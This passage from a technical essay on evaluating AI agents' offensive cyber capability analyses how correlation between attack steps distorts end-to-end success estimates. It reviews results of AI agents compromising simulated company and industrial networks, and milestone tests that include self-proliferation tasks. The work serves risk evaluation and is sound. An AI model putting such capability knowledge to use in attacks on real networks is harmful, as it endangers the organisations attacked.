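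Attacks on unfamiliar targets fail almost immediately, so familiar targets account for 90 per cent of the attacks that pass one step and 99 per cent of those that pass two. After that, each further step stops only about a tenth of the remaining attacks, while the product rule keeps halving the predicted number.

The true probability is 1.6 times the product rule's value for two steps, 9.4 times for five and about 180 times for ten. After the first few steps, each extra step multiplies this ratio by about 1.8, which is 0.9 divided by 0.5. The absolute gap peaks at about 27 percentage points at four steps and shrinks to 17 points at ten, because both probabilities are approaching zero. The ratio is the better measure for an evaluator who wants to know whether an attack is a one-in-a-thousand event or a one-in-six event.

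Knowing the correlation between each pair of steps is not enough to correct the estimate for a long chain. In another population, every step always succeeds on 32 per cent of targets, never succeeds on another 32 per cent, and succeeds half the time on the rest. The average success probability is again 0.5, and two steps again succeed together with probability 0.41, so every pair has the same correlation as before. But ten steps all succeed with probability 0.32, compared with 0.174 in the table. Eckhardt and Lee similarly doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe how programs fail together, and instead modelled how the failure probability varies over the inputs.

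### Steps that nearly always or almost never succeed

The size of the error also depends on how likely each step is to succeed. For two steps, dividing the true joint probability by the product rule's value gives

P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)) = 1 + ρ × √((1 − P(A)) / P(A)) × √((1 − P(B)) / P(B))

The correlation ρ between A1 and B in the running example is 0.64. Keeping that correlation but changing both success probabilities gives these results:

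| Success probability of each step | True joint probability divided by the product |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.006 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 |
| 0.5 | 1.64 |
| 0.1 | 6.8 |
| 0.01 | 64 |

When each of the two steps succeeds 99 per cent of the time, there are too few failures for their overlap to matter. Even if the two steps failed in exactly the same attacks, both would succeed in 99 per cent of attacks instead of the 98.01 per cent the product rule gives.

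Small errors of this kind can add up over a long chain. For five steps at 0.99, the product rule gives 0.951, but the true value could be as high as 0.99, about 4 per cent more. For fifty such steps, the rule gives 0.605, and the true value could still be as high as 0.99. The step probabilities therefore count as "near 1" only if the failure probabilities add up to a small total.

At the other extreme, a weak correlation can produce a very large relative error. Eckhardt and Lee considered a population of programs that all handle the same 99 per cent or so of inputs correctly. On each of the remaining inputs, between 1 and 10 per cent of the programs fail, and the higher failure rates are rarer. A randomly chosen program fails on a randomly chosen input with probability 0.0002. The correlation between the failures of two programs is only about 0.03, but the two fail together about 145 times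 as often as the product rule predicts.

Eckhardt and Lee calculated what this would mean for a system of five programs that vote. Voting cuts the failure probability by a factor of about a hundred compared with one program, whereas the factor would be more than 100,000 if the programs failed independently. Getting the failure probability below one in a billion takes seventeen programs, rather than the five that would be enough under independence. They had no data on how failure probabilities vary over inputs, so they chose a distribution that seemed reasonable. The example therefore shows how sensitive the calculation is, but not how strongly real programs depend on one another.

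The same sensitivity applies to attack trees, because two programs that cover for each other are like two defences that an attacker has to beat. Both have to fail, so the joint failure is an AND node. An analyst who multiplies several small probabilities and concludes that an attack is practically impossible is relying heavily on the correlation being zero.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

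N-version programming means writing several versions of a program so that they can check one another. Its cost long restricted it mostly to safety-critical systems, but according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have begun to experiment with it again now that language models can write programs cheaply. The best-known test of whether such versions fail independently dates from 1986.

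In Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to process simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more random cases and compared the results with those of a program that had already been tested extensively.

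The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 per cent of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when about 126 would be expected if failures were independent, judging by the test statistic that Knight and Leveson report. On two cases, eight programs failed together.

The dependence varied greatly from pair to pair. One program from Virginia failed 323 times, and one program from California failed on all of those cases. Since the Californian program failed on only 936 of the million cases, independence would predict less than one joint failure. Another pair failed together 15 times, not far from the roughly 11 that independence predicts.

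Knight and Leveson traced some of the joint failures to similar mistakes. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which went wrong in borderline cases because the programs calculated with limited precision. More than one student, when checking whether three points lie on a line, forgot that the angle between them can be 0 as well as 180 degrees. About half of all the faults occurred in at least two programs. This may be because some parts of the problem are harder for everyone, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, or because debugging had already caught most of the faults that were peculiar to one program.

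Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not extend to other applications. Their programs had at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Some proponents of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson objected in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had made inaccurate statements about it.

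Littlewood and colleagues report that systems using a majority vote among three of the experiment's programs were still, on average, about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs. By analogy, a second defence can still make an attack much less likely even if the same agent tends to beat both, though the reduction is smaller than the product rule implies.

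Hardware engineers adjust for joint failures by estimating a β-factor, the probability that when one component fails, a common cause has made the others fail too. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) describes a three-component system that must fail less than once in a thousand uses and can tolerate the failure of any one component. If failures were independent, each component could have a failure probability of up to 0.018, but with realistic β-factors the limit is about 0.005. Littlewood also questions whether β stays the same as components improve, since work that removes individual failures may not remove common-cause ones. The same doubt applies when an evaluator measures the dependence between an agent's steps and uses that figure for a more capable agent.

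### Diverse methods and negative covariance

Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes all the programs come from the same population, so an input that is hard for one is hard for the others. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs written by deliberately different methods, such as different programming languages or testing procedures. Let f_A and f_B be the probabilities that programs written by methods A and B fail on a given input. As with two steps of an attack, the probability that both programs fail equals the product of their average failure probabilities plus the covariance of f_A and f_B. If the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

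Mixing methods has an advantage even when the covariance is positive. Because (f_A − f_B)² is never negative, the average of f_A × f_B is at most the midpoint of the averages of f_A² and f_B². The probability that both programs in a mixed pair fail is therefore no higher than the average of the probabilities for a pair using only method A and a pair using only method B. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a mixed pair can still do worse than two programs from the better method. They add that the advantage does not carry over to majority votes among three programs, where using different methods can sometimes make the system less reliable.

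Evidence of negative covariance is limited. Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation between methods from two data sets. It was positive for the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment and negative for an experiment with deliberately inserted errors. Littlewood and colleagues call the second experiment "rather a contrived one", and in their view nobody could yet justify assuming a negative correlation for a real system.

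The covariance in the running example becomes negative if B is reversed, so that it succeeds with probability 0.1 where A1 succeeds with probability 0.9, and with 0.9 where A1 succeeds with 0.1. All the average leaf values stay the same. This could happen if organisations with familiar public-facing software tended to run unusual software on their internal machines, and vice versa. The attacker then gets past entry and B with probability 0.093 on the first kind of target and 0.333 on the second, or 0.213 on average. Multiplying by 0.6 for C gives an end-to-end probability of 0.128, so the product rule's 0.195 is too high. The earlier proof does not apply because B gets harder as A1 gets easier.

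A defender could try to make the covariance negative by buying internal systems from a different supplier than the public-facing ones, but this is not enough by itself. If the agent knows both suppliers' products well, or if the organisation is slow to update all of its software, targets that are easy at entry will still tend to be easy at B.

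## What do measurements of AI agents say about dependence between steps?

AI models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Researchers often summarize this pattern with a first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that varies most from model to model, or with a capability index that places every model on one scale. These correlations are measured across models, so they don't show whether one agent's steps tend to succeed or fail together from attack to attack, which is what the covariance in an attack tree measures.

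### Correlation between models

Suppose model X succeeds at steps A1 and B with probability 0.2 each, and model Y with probability 0.8 each. The success rates at A1 and B are then perfectly correlated across the two models. If the two steps are independent for each model, X succeeds at both with probability 0.04 and Y with probability 0.64, as the product rule predicts. The steps are correlated only when an analyst pools attacks by X and Y. If the pool contains equal numbers of attacks by each model, each step succeeds in half of them, and both succeed in 34 per cent, while the product rule predicts 25 per cent.

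In general, the covariance in a mixed set of attacks has two parts:

Cov(A, B) = average covariance within each model + covariance of the models' success rates

In the example, the first part is 0 and the second is 0.09. Benchmark scores contain information only about the second part. For example, a third model, Z, might succeed at each step half the time. If Z behaves like the agent in the running example, it succeeds at both A1 and B on 41 per cent of targets. If its steps are independent, it does so on 25 per cent. Its benchmark scores are the same in both cases, and the correlation across the three models remains perfect.

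The figure of 0.34 is correct if the evaluator knows only that the attacker is equally likely to use X or Y, because the reference population then includes both, but it is wrong for a forecast about one named model.

Security tests show the same pattern across models. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI agents on 110 vulnerabilities in 15 web applications and on eight simulated company networks, where they had to spread between machines. Across the six agents, average success rates on the two sets of tasks have a correlation of 0.81, and the rankings agree apart from one tie. However, each run covered only one set, so the correlation cannot show whether an agent that breaks into a particular organisation's web application is also more likely to spread through its network.

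Other comparisons between models also don't show whether steps are dependent, since the differences could be just as large if every model's steps were independent. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives success rates on isolated expert-level tasks of 71.4 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 68.6 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview, against 52.4 and 48.6 per cent for two other models. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were also the first two models to complete a long simulated attack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three of the company's test suites, with an average success rate of 59 per cent against 27 per cent on one of them.

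### Correlation within a run

Measuring dependence between steps within a run requires a record of each step's outcome. Lin and colleagues made two such measurements and found no other direct ones in the literature they surveyed.

In Lin and colleagues' first experiment, a model answered chains of four unrelated questions, in one continuous conversation or in four separate ones. The questions were either school mathematics problems or trivia, which gave four conditions with 150 chains each. No answer affected the next question, so the shared conversation was the only possible link between steps. The correlation between errors was close to zero in three conditions. For mathematics problems in a shared conversation, it was 0.089, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.023 to 0.159. They consider this weak evidence, because one marginal result among four tests could easily be due to chance.

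Even if the correlation is real, it is small. Two steps that each succeed half the time would both succeed with probability 0.272, compared with 0.25 if they were independent. In the same condition, the model was overconfident, and multiplying its stated confidences instead of its actual success rates introduced an error of 0.468, about ten times the 0.048 that Lin and colleagues attribute to dependence.

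Their second experiment used ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent has to find and move objects. Each action changes the situation in which the agent chooses the next one. Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small open model, played 512 episodes of up to 50 steps across 134 games. Llama-3.1-8B played 416 usable episodes. Because the agents played most games several times, Lin and colleagues could compare episodes of equal difficulty.

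They measured what they call prefix coupling. Let p_k be the marginal success probability of step k, q_k its success probability given that all earlier steps succeeded, and R_{k−1} the probability that they all did. The prefix coupling ρ_k is the correlation between success at step k and success at all the earlier steps. The covariance of these two events is R_{k−1} × (q_k − p_k), and dividing it by their standard deviations gives ρ_k, so

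q_k − p_k = ρ_k × √(p_k(1 − p_k)) × √((1 − R_{k−1}) / R_{k−1})

The last factor grows as fewer runs remain free of errors. For example, with p_k = 0.96 and ρ_k = 0.08, the conditional probability exceeds the marginal probability by 0.5 percentage points when 90 per cent of runs are still free of errors, and by 2.4 points when 30 per cent are.

This formula also gives a bound on the error of the product rule. If we replace the marginal probabilities in the product with conditional ones, one at a time, each replacement changes the product by at most |q_k − p_k|, because all the other factors are at most 1. The total error is therefore at most the sum of these differences.

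The results depend heavily on what counts as a successful step. ALFWorld includes an expert planner that can calculate how many actions remain until the goal. Under the most lenient definition, a step succeeds if it does not increase that number. Other definitions require that the environment accept the action, or that the action bring the goal closer. The table gives the prefix coupling among episodes of the same game, with 95 per cent intervals.

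| A step succeeds if it | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| does not increase the distance to the goal | 0.035 (0.002 to 0.067) | 0.021 (−0.006 to 0.047) |
| is an action the environment accepts | 0.178 (0.123 to 0.236) | 0.267 (0.202 to 0.329) |
| brings the goal closer | 0.395 (0.304 to 0.478) | 0.265 (0.119 to 0.404) |

For Qwen under the lenient definition, the coupling rises from 0.035 to 0.079 when all games are pooled, as expected if some games are harder than others at every step. Lin and colleagues attribute the coupling that remains within a single game to errors that spread from step to step. However, episodes that happened to start with a better plan could produce the same correlation.

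Under the lenient definition, the product of Qwen's marginal probabilities over 20 steps is 0.490, whereas the agent's actual probability of completing 20 steps without an error is 0.622. The difference of 0.132 is within the bound of 0.233. Over 50 steps, the product is 0.139 and the actual probability is 0.274, about twice as high. The bound is then 0.757, so it constrains the difference very little. The 50-step figures also describe a harder set of cases, because they exclude episodes in which the agent reached the goal early.

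These errors are small compared with those in the invented example of two kinds of target, partly because the household steps succeed about 96 per cent of the time. Over the first 20 steps, the conditional probability averages only about one percentage point above the marginal one. The errors could be quite different for an attack with a few difficult steps.

Errors in ALFWorld also had consequences that the coupling does not capture. In 201 of Qwen's 512 episodes, at least one step took the agent further from its goal. The agent later recovered in 60 per cent of those, at least as measured by the number of actions still needed to reach the goal. Yet only 10 per cent of the 201 episodes succeeded, compared with about 78 per cent of the 311 episodes without such a step. Lin and colleagues attribute the low success rate to the steps spent on recovery, which left too few to finish the task.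 Part of the difference may instead reflect reverse causation, since an episode that is failing for another reason lasts longer and gives the agent more chances to make a mistake.

The experiment, which used small models on household tasks, shows that dependence between steps occurs in at least one environment where an agent acts on the results of its earlier actions. Lin and colleagues also tested a frontier model, but only on question-answering tasks that took it fewer than three steps on average. Nobody has published the same measurement for a frontier model's attack steps.

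### Repeated attempts at the same vulnerability

Security benchmarks do show how much success varies from target to target. Liu and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 three times on each web application in their tests. It found 31 of the 110 vulnerabilities in at least one run and 17 in at least two, with an average success rate of 16.06 per cent per run. It therefore found 14 vulnerabilities once, 12 twice and 5 in all three runs.

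Two runs therefore both found a given vulnerability about 8.2 per cent of the time, while the product rule gives 2.6 per cent. As in Milletarì and Kundu's example of repeated attempts, the difference reflects the variance in success probability, here from one vulnerability to another. This variance also reduces the benefit of extra attempts. Three independent runs with a success rate of 16.06 per cent would find a given vulnerability at least once 41 per cent of the time, but GPT-5.5 did so only 28 per cent of the time.

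Like the *CWE-bench* results, these show that difficulty varies greatly between targets, but not whether a target that is easy at A1 is also easy at B.

The results from the simulated company networks come closer to answering that question. The best agents took over nearly every machine in some networks but got no further than the entry point in others. This looks like strong positive dependence between machines, but the networks are built so that an agent can reach many machines only through others. A single failure at the entry point can therefore explain a complete lack of progress, even if the agent would have done well further in.

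Liu and colleagues also describe individual failures. In one network, agents took over an internal wiki but did not search it systematically for the passwords they needed next. In another, GPT-5.5 tried a ready-made exploit on a machine in one run and failed, but broke in during a different run by writing its own. The first case suggests a weakness at one step, and the second suggests a difference between runs. Neither shows whether a run that goes well at one step tends to go well at the next.

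### The AI Security Institute's simulated attacks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published results for longer attacks on simulated networks, known as cyber ranges. Its range *The Last Ones* has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to taking over a whole company network. According to AISI, the range contains about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes a second range, *Cooling Tower*, which simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

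In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attack on *The Last Ones*. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens. Most runs of several older models had a limit of 10 million, as did all runs of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7.

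Mythos Preview did not complete *Cooling Tower*. It got stuck in the part of the range made up of ordinary office computers, so the result provides little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. Entering the result in an attack tree as a low success rate for the industrial steps would be a mistake.

Within weeks, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview completed *The Last Ones* in 6 of 10 runs and *Cooling Tower* in 3 of 10. It also reported that GPT-5.5 completed *The Last Ones* in 3 of 10 runs, whereas Digital Watch had earlier reported 2 of 10. GPT-5.5 again averaged around 22 steps, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

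These publications give averages, the number of complete runs and, in charts, the range between the best and worst run. They do not list which steps succeeded in which run, so any conclusion about dependence must be inferred from these summary figures.

### Can the totals reveal correlation?

Suppose the 32 steps come in a fixed order, each succeeds independently with the same probability p, and a run ends at its first failure. The probability of a complete run is p³². The expected number of completed steps is p + p² + … + p³², because the agent completes step k only if the first k steps all succeed. No value of p matches both of the April figures for Mythos Preview:

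| | Step probability | Complete runs | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model fitted to the complete runs | 0.963 | 30% | 18 |
| Model fitted to the average | 0.976 | 46% | 22 |
| AISI's result | | 30% | 22 |

AISI's result of 30 per cent complete runs is below the 46 per cent expected for independent steps, and the most natural kind of correlation would widen the gap. Suppose a shared skill varies between runs, so that p is high in some and low in others. For a given average number of steps, this increases the share of complete runs. In the extreme case, where each run completes every step or none, an average of 22 steps requires 69 per cent of runs to be complete.

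A single difficult step can account for both the completion rate and the average number of steps completed, without any dependence between steps. If step 19 succeeds with probability 0.3 and all the others always succeed, 30 per cent of runs are complete and the average is 18 + 0.3 × 14 = 22.2 steps. The incomplete runs seem to have stopped fairly late. Three runs completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, whereas the equal-step model with p = 0.976 predicts an average of about 13 for incomplete runs.

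The two ranges also show that steps are not interchangeable. The later version of Mythos Preview would need a success probability of 0.984 per step to complete *The Last Ones* in 60 per cent of runs, but only 0.842 to complete *Cooling Tower* in 30 per cent. The designer of the range decides how much work counts as one step.

The calculation assumes that a run with 22 completed steps completed the first 22. That may not hold if an agent can skip a step and return to it later or not at all. In the extreme case, the agent attempts all 32 steps regardless of earlier failures. An average of 22 completed steps then implies a success probability of about 0.69 per step, and independence predicts about six complete runs in a million. Three complete runs out of ten would be overwhelming evidence of positive dependence. The same totals can therefore include fewer complete runs than independence predicts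 or far more, depending on whether a failed step prevents the agent from attempting later ones.

A run can also stop because it runs out of tokens, even if the agent has not failed at any step. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached 100 million tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), which used AISI's data on *The Last Ones* among other benchmarks, warns that a low score may reflect the token limit rather than a lack of ability. A limit makes later steps look harder, because slow runs never reach them. It can also make the steps dependent on one another, because they share one token budget. More tokens do not help every model, though. In AISI's chart, as described in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, the performance of older models such as GPT-4o levels off early,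 while that of the newest models rises steeply beyond a million tokens.

Ten runs are too few to rule out even the equal-step model. If p were 0.976, there would be about a one in four chance that three or fewer of the ten runs would be complete. If p were 0.963, the expected average over ten runs would be 18 steps, with a standard error of almost 4, so an average of 22 would be only about one standard error above it.

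### Success by depth in RangeBench

*RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger set of attacks on shorter chains. It builds networks automatically by combining known vulnerabilities. The resulting benchmark, RangeBench, has 287 different chains of three vulnerable machines, each placed in four networks of different sizes, for a total of 1,148 ranges. The agent can reach the second machine only from the first, and the third only from the second. Four models each attempted every range once, with a limit of one hour and 300 turns per run. In the main test, the models were given the network layout and each machine's vulnerability.

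The next table shows how often each model took over the first machine, the first two, and all three. For the last three models, the figure for the first two machines is calculated from the average share of the chain they completed. The final two columns are conditional probabilities calculated from the other columns.

| Model | First machine | First two | All three | Second, given first | Third, given first two |
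|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8% | 64.2% | 55.7% | 87% | 87% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 49.6% | 41.2% | 79% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8% | 44.6% | 36.2% | 77% | 81% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44.3% | 30.9% | 23.5% | 70% | 76% |

Jiang and colleagues emphasize that between 24.5 and 47 per cent of the runs that took over the first machine failed to complete the chain. But every model was more likely to succeed at the second machine, once it got there, than at the first. If the three machines were equally difficult and success at each were independent, GPT-5.6-Luna would complete 0.443³, or about 9 per cent, of chains, but it completed 23.5 per cent, 2.7 times as many. Its success rates at the three machines, counting only the runs that reached each one, were 44, 70 and 76 per cent. These resemble the 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 from the earlier example in which the success probability varied uniformly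 between targets.

A shared skill is a plausible explanation. Jiang and colleagues note that the models may have been familiar with some of the vulnerabilities, and networks with more machines lowered every model's success rate by about 10 percentage points. Familiarity and network size could each affect several steps of the same attack.

However, the later machines may be easier to attack. The first vulnerability has to give the agent a position from which it can attack the next machine, while the last does not. Jiang and colleagues also kept only ranges in which another agent, given instructions for each vulnerability, had completed the whole attack. This removed 38 per cent of the candidate ranges, including some whose later steps did not work from the earlier machines.

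How a benchmark treats refusals also affects the measured dependence. Jiang and colleagues count a run as a failure if the model refuses or gives up early. A model that refuses at the start fails at all three machines, which adds positive dependence even if its technical successes at the machines are independent. Liu and colleagues instead excluded 12 runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue. Either choice can be reasonable, but an estimate of dependence from one benchmark may not apply to the other.

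The conditional probabilities also change with what the attacker is told. Jiang and colleagues collected further runs in which Kimi-K3 was given only the entry address and the final objective. It took over the first machine in 46 per cent of these runs and completed the chain in 15 per cent. About a third of the attacks that took over the first machine therefore completed the chain, compared with about three-quarters when Kimi-K3 had full information.

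Such runs could not show whether the steps are dependent, however many were done, because an attack that ends at its first failure only provides data on each step's success rate given that the earlier steps succeeded. Three independent steps with success probabilities of 0.738, 0.870 and 0.868 would produce exactly the results for Kimi-K3. So would three positively dependent steps that each have a marginal probability of 0.738. The product of the marginal probabilities is 0.557 in the first case, which is correct, and 0.40 in the second, which is much too low. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator needs to know how often the agent would succeed at the later machines in the attacks that never reached them. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that separating the difficulty of later steps from the difficulty of sustaining a long attack would require runs that begin from a standardized foothold,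 which their experiments did not include.

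## Does testing each step from a prepared starting point solve the problem?

Jiang and colleagues lacked prepared-start tests, which would have begun from a standardized foothold. In these tests, the evaluator completes the earlier steps and the agent attempts only the next one. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used such tests to estimate end-to-end probabilities in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). Some of their tasks concerned self-proliferation, such as an agent setting up its own infrastructure. An agent may complete such a task so rarely that a hundred full runs would all fail, and the evaluator could not tell a one-in-a-thousand chance from one in a million.

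Their milestone method divides the task into milestones that the agent has to pass in a fixed order. The evaluator starts the agent at each milestone as if it had already passed the earlier ones, repeats this several times, and multiplies the success rates. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, write the calculation as

P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ given M₁) × … × P(Mₙ given Mₙ₋₁)

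The method makes much better use of a limited number of runs. Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent passes each with probability 1/20. Out of 100 complete runs, about five reach the second milestone, and probably none passes it. With 100 attempts at each milestone instead, the variance of the estimate is about a tenth as large. Højmark and colleagues show that splitting a task never increases the variance for a given number of samples, provided that the milestone rates multiply to the task's success probability.

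The chain rule requires the success rate at M₂ among runs that passed M₁. Testing M₂ from a prepared starting point may give a different rate, even though the formula looks the same.

### Passing a step selects the targets

If an evaluator in the running example prepares a foothold on 1,000 randomly chosen targets, step B succeeds on 450 of the 500 familiar targets and 50 of the 500 unfamiliar ones, a success rate of 0.5. In real attacks, the agent reaches B only after passing step A1, which it does on 450 familiar targets and 50 unfamiliar ones. B then succeeds in 410 of these 500 attacks, a success rate of 0.82.

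Both figures can be described as "B given A1". In the prepared-start test, the evaluator completes A1 on every target, so half of the targets are still familiar. In the attacks, the agent must complete A1 itself, and nine-tenths of the targets where it succeeds are familiar. Prepared starts on all targets therefore measure the marginal probability of B. For an attack through A1 alone, the milestone method gives 0.15, the same as the product rule, instead of the correct 0.246.

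The selection effect disappears if the evaluator multiplies the rates for each target before averaging. A1 and B both succeed with probability 0.81 on a familiar target and 0.01 on an unfamiliar one, which averages 0.41. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, recommend this order of calculation for any varied set of tasks. They propose comparing the predicted success rate with the actual one through a "horizon residual",

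Γ = log(predicted rate / actual rate)

A positive residual means that complete runs succeed less often than the separate stages predict, and a negative residual means that they succeed more often. For the whole running example, the averaged prepared-start rates give Γ = log(0.195 / 0.262), or about −0.30. Peng and colleagues suggest that a negative residual may come from feedback, adaptation or recovery during a complete run. None of these occurs in the example, where the residual is negative only because the evaluator averaged the rates before multiplying them.

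Multiplying success rates within each target is not enough if runs against the same target also differ. Suppose half of the runs against one target begin with a good plan, which gives A1 and B a success probability of 0.9 each. The other half begin with a poor plan, which gives each step 0.1. A fresh agent at a prepared foothold has to form a new plan, so it passes B half the time. An agent that has passed A1 probably already has a good plan, and it passes B with probability 0.82. These numbers match the earlier example, but here the evaluator would estimate the chance of passing both steps as 0.25 instead of 0.41, even with unlimited tests on the right target.

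### A test on ten tasks

Højmark and colleagues compared the milestone method with complete runs on ten tasks that involved running programs and solving logic and maths problems. GPT-4o attempted six of the tasks and GPT-3.5 attempted the other four. Both models are now very old. Each task had two to eight milestones, and the agent made 100 complete runs of every task and 100 attempts at every milestone.

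Phuong and colleagues had started the agent from human-written solutions to the earlier milestones. Højmark and colleagues instead drew each starting point at random from the agent's own successful runs at the previous milestone, and used a human-written solution only if there were no successful runs.

Under strict grading, a complete run counted as a success only if the agent submitted the correct answer to every milestone in the right order. The actual success rate then fell within the milestone method's 97.5 per cent interval on nine of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, seven of the ten actual rates fell outside the intervals, and all seven estimates were too low. On a scavenger hunt with five puzzles, for example, the milestone estimate was 39 per cent and the actual rate was 79 per cent.

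Højmark and colleagues attribute these underestimates to alternative solution paths, not to correlation between steps. An agent may complete milestones in a different order or skip one. One of their subtasks had only 12 possible answers, so an agent that had failed the previous milestone could still guess correctly. In an attack tree, the corresponding mistake is leaving out a branch of an OR node, and more accurate conditional probabilities for the existing branches don't correct it.

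The good agreement under strict grading is not evidence against the selection effect either. Each task was a single fixed problem, so passing the first milestone could not select easier problems. Because the agent continued from its own successful runs, any advantage from a good start also carried over to the next milestone. To detect the selection effect, an experiment would need many versions of a task, of varying difficulty, and would need to average the success rate at each milestone across those versions.

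The exception under strict grading was a task in which GPT-3.5 had to modify a program, run it, and modify it again based on the output. It passed the first milestone in only seven of 100 attempts, and those seven solutions were poor. When the second milestone started from them, the milestone method gave an estimated overall success rate of 0.1 per cent, compared with 1 per cent in complete runs. When Højmark and colleagues repeated the second milestone from a human-written solution, the estimate rose to 4.3 per cent. GPT-3.5 must therefore have passed the second milestone at least about half the time from the human's program, but at most about 2 per cent of the time from its own.

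The human-written start thus led to an overestimate, the opposite of the error in the running example. The size of the overestimate is hard to know because the 1 per cent figure comes from a single success in 100 runs. If the true rate were 4.3 per cent, 100 runs would still produce at most one success about 7 per cent of the time.

### Clean starts and the agent's own work

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) makes a larger comparison, in software maintenance, between prepared starts and an agent's own work. It uses 100 chains of related bugs from open-source Python projects, 97 of them with three bugs. Seven models tried to fix every bug in two conditions. In one, the code already contained the developers' correct fixes for the earlier bugs. In the other, the agent continued from the code it had left after working on those bugs. The average success rate per bug was 58.9 per cent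 with the developers' fixes and 36.5 per cent when agents continued from their own code.

This drop exaggerates the problem for an attack in which every step must succeed. Jin and colleagues let the agent continue after a failed fix, so many of its later attempts began from code that was still broken. An attacker who failed to gain entry could not attempt the later steps. The average share of chains in which the agent fixed every bug fell much less, from 20.0 to 17.0 per cent.

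Because the agent continued after failures, the experiment also shows how often each step succeeds whether or not the earlier ones did, which the RangeBench results could not show. The table compares products of success rates with the share of chains in which a model fixed every bug. The figures are averages over three ways of managing the agent's context, and the products use only the three-bug chains.

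| Model | Product of rates, prepared starts | Whole chain fixed, prepared starts | Whole chain fixed, own work | Product of rates, own work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 32.7% | 23.7% | 22.7% | 7.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.4% | 22.3% | 18.3% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.5% | 19.7% | 19.0% | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11.5% | 12.7% | 9.0% | 1.7% |

When GPT-5.5 worked from its own code, it fixed the first bug in 62.5 per cent of chains, the second in 40.5 per cent and the third in 28.2 per cent. If these fixes were independent, it would have fixed all three in 7.1 per cent of chains, but it did so in 22.7 per cent. This shows strong positive dependence within a single model, at least for bug fixes. Much of the dependence is probably carry-over from earlier steps. In one of the three context settings, 48 per cent of the failures on second and third bugs were on bugs that the same model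 could fix from a prepared start.

The milestone method would multiply the success rates from prepared starts. This product was too high for all seven models, by about 1 to 11 percentage points. For GPT-5.5, unusually clean starting code explains little of the error. The model fixed every bug in 23.7 per cent of chains when each bug had its own prepared start, and in 22.7 per cent when it worked from its own code. Most of the error comes from multiplying averages over different chains, which gives 32.7 per cent.

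Multiplying averages made the estimate too low in the running example. Here it made the estimate too high, probably because of how Jin and colleagues chose the chains. They kept only those in which another model, Qwen3.7-Max, had fixed more than half of the bugs from prepared starts. In a chain of three, Qwen could fail on at most one bug, so a failure on any bug guaranteed success on the other two. This makes Qwen's outcomes negatively dependent, and other models that find the same bugs difficult will show some of the same pattern. The selection also removes the chains on which an agent fails at every step, which correspond to the unfamiliar targets in the running example.

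*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger gap between the two kinds of start. Agents scored above 80 per cent on separate stages of software development, but at most 38.03 per cent when they had to build on their own code. The score combines how much new functionality works with how little old functionality breaks, so it is not a success probability that an evaluator could multiply. As in *ChainSWE*, the lower score also includes stages that the agent attempted after earlier failures.

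A prepared start can therefore be wrong in two ways. It includes targets that the agent would not have reached, which lowers the success rate in the running example, and it removes the consequences of the agent's earlier work, which often raises the rate. If a messy entry reduced the agent's success rate at B by about two-fifths on both kinds of target, the correct value would fall from 0.82 to 0.5. The prepared-start test would then be correct only because the two errors cancelled out, and it could be wrong again for an agent with better technique.

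### When every prepared start fails

Evaluators often want an upper limit on the risk from an agent that failed every test. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride et al., 2026) studies how many such failures are needed to show that a long series of attempts is unlikely to succeed. Its limits hold only if the agent's chance of passing a milestone never exceeds the chance measured in the tests, whatever happened earlier in the attack, so limiting the average chance is not enough.

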